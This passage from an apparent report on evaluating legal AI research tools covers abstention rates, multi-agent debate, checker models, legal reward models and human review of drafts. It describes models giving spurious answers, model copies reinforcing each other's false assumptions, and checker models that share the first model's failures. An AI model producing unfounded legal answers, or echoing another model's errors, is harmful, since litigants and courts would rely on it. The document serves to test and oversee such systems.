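|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00 / 13.33 | 8.89 / 73.33 | 90.30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.78 / 26.67 | 1.11 / 92.22 | 88.58 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 11.11 / 87.78 | 8.89 / 87.78 | 94.18 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.00 / 42.22 | 2.22 / 92.22 | 96.51 |

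*Percentages from Zhang and Ashley, with 90 triples of each kind. The middle columns show abstention rates. The long prompt asks a single model to abstain where there is no basis.*

The method raised every model's abstention rate, but on triples with no shared factor, Llama-4-Maverick abstained 88% of the time and GPT-4o only 13%, even though the Factor Analyst's instructions named this exact defect. Having two agents argue opposite sides without the separate checks barely helped, and no model abstained on more than 7% of either kind of triple.

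The higher rates for precedents on the wrong side are harder to interpret, because a lawyer would try swapping the two precedents. Zhang and colleagues expected models to do something similar in the reordered test described earlier, so the same response would count as correct abstention in one experiment and false abstention in the other.

Zhang and Ashley give no false abstention rate for arguable triples, but by the same reasoning as in the first three-ply test, the recall figures limit it to about 6% for Llama-4-Maverick and 10% for GPT-4o. Maverick's improvement is therefore real and not the result of a general tendency to refuse. It's less clear that the improvement requires 18 calls, because the paper doesn't report testing a single model with the Factor Analyst's exact instruction.

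A program can compare coded lists, so the reflective method would be worth using mainly for cases written as prose, which the paper didn't test.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A different model may catch errors that the first one misses, though about half of the wrong citations still got past the agreement gate in *Commit or Abstain?*. Several copies of one model are less useful. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave three copies of a model different expert roles and had them discuss whether articles of Japan's Civil Code supported a statement, then vote.

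Nguyen and colleagues found that, for what they call mid-tier models, unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time and split votes 48%. About a quarter of the votes were split. The researchers suggest sending those to a person and automating the rest. But about 30% of unanimous votes were wrong, so more than a fifth of all questions would get a wrong answer that nobody reviewed. These figures imply an overall accuracy of about 65%. Only the weakest of the four models they tested had an accuracy close to that, so stronger models should do better.

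The whole group failed on 17% to 24% of questions, mostly because the answer required legal knowledge that wasn't in the supplied text. Longer discussion also lowered accuracy. In one example, all three copies were right at first, but one raised a mistaken objection and the others adopted it. Outside law, *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that models had reinforced each other's false assumptions in 65 of 100 failed debates.

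An acceptance test can measure how often two models fail on the same tasks. In the caseload above, 100 spurious answers would reach the checker. If the checker misses 25% of infeasible tasks and its errors are unrelated to the first model's, 25 spurious answers will get through. If it misses the same tasks as the first model, all 100 could get through. The vendor should therefore report how often both models fail on the same task, as well as each model's failure rate.

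### Training a model to prefer grounded answers

A reward model scores replies, so a system can use it to choose among drafts or train another model. Most reward models learn from general preferences for helpful, fluent replies. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, from September 2026, trained reward models to score replies higher when the supplied legal sources support them, and to score abstention higher when the sources don't contain the answer.

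The researchers began with 100 expert-written questions about Victorian criminal law. For each question, they prepared three sets of passages that included the answer and three that didn't. Four models wrote 2,400 replies, and another model graded them. The researchers then made 1,220 pairs from these replies, each with a preferred reply and a rejected one. In 347 pairs, the passages lacked the answer, so the researchers preferred the reply that abstained. In another 610, the passages contained it and the preferred reply attempted an answer, which should discourage models from abstaining when the answer is available.

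On the legal pairs, a reply's score is the average log-probability of its tokens:

Score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

Here, T is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model assigns to a token, given the question, the passages and the reply so far. The model gets a pair right if the preferred reply scores higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

Ministral-8B, a small open model, was right on 59.3% of the legal pairs before training and 61.9% after training on the original pairs. Abstentions were about 11 tokens long and answers were closer to 100, so length could influence the scores as much as content. When the researchers rewrote the replies to similar lengths, accuracy rose to 81.8%. Adding pairs from a general benchmark raised it to 84.9%.

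Some of this gain may come from learning the style of the rewritten replies, because the researchers rewrote the test pairs too. Gains on US material were smaller. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4% on questions about housing statutes, but only from 56.4% to 60.7% on 117 bar exam questions. The bar exam gain could easily be due to chance.

The paper tests only whether the models rank replies correctly. It doesn't show that a research tool would write better answers with their help, and legal experts haven't checked the graded replies. A reward model ranks whatever drafts it receives, so one will come first even if they all contain a spurious argument. A system that chooses among drafts should therefore always include an abstention among them.

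### Checking citations and reading the source

A citation checker can look for invented cases and altered quotations in a draft, but it would probably miss an unsound argument built from true facts. A person still needs to read the source and check whether it supports the conclusion.

One objection is that reviewers come to trust the model. In the caseload above, about one answer in 91 is spurious, so a reviewer could read dozens of sound answers before meeting a spurious one. The errors that reach her have also passed every earlier check, so they are probably more convincing than average.

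Requiring the reviewer to click "approve" gives little assurance that she read anything. A court could instead ask her to mark the passage that supports each conclusion and, for each precedent, name the fact it shares with the case. It could also mix infeasible tasks with known defects into her ordinary work, and remove them before any draft leaves the office. A reviewer who catches all 30 planted errors could still miss nearly 10% of such errors in the long run, because the sample is small.

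### Dividing the work

| Measure | Who should do it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test of all five defects | Vendor, with a smaller private test by the court or firm | Proposal; researchers have tested the defects separately |
| Program checks | Vendor builds them; court or firm sets the required fields | Proposal; exact on coded lists, unproven on full case files |
| Explicit way to abstain | Vendor | Tested; results vary widely with model and wording |
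| Verification call | Vendor | Tested on short tax cases and lists of factors |
| Second model | Vendor, reporting shared failures | Tested on multiple-choice and yes/no questions |
| Legal reward model | Vendor | Tested as a scorer, not in a working tool |
| Citation check | Whoever signs the filing, with the vendor's software | Tested on briefs; misses errors and raises false alarms |
| Reading the source | Whoever signs the filing, or the judge | Courts already expect it; planted errors are a proposal |

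The vendor should run the main test because it knows when the model or prompt is about to change. It should publish the results for each kind of defect and tell buyers about a change before making it. Because vendors have an incentive to choose easy infeasible tasks, the buyer also needs a private test drawn from its own files. Only the buyer can estimate how many of its requests are infeasible, and it has to decide how much worse a spurious answer is than a needless refusal.

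A lawyer who signs a brief remains responsible for it even if the product passed every test, but a vendor can make her job easier by linking each statement to the exact passage it is based on.

Self-represented people have no lawyer to do this reading, so the court or vendor has to do more of the work. A court that offers a tool to the public should test it on accounts written by laypeople, with the omissions left in, and should have staff available when the tool declines to answer. A vendor that sells directly to the public, with no court or lawyer involved, should do both.
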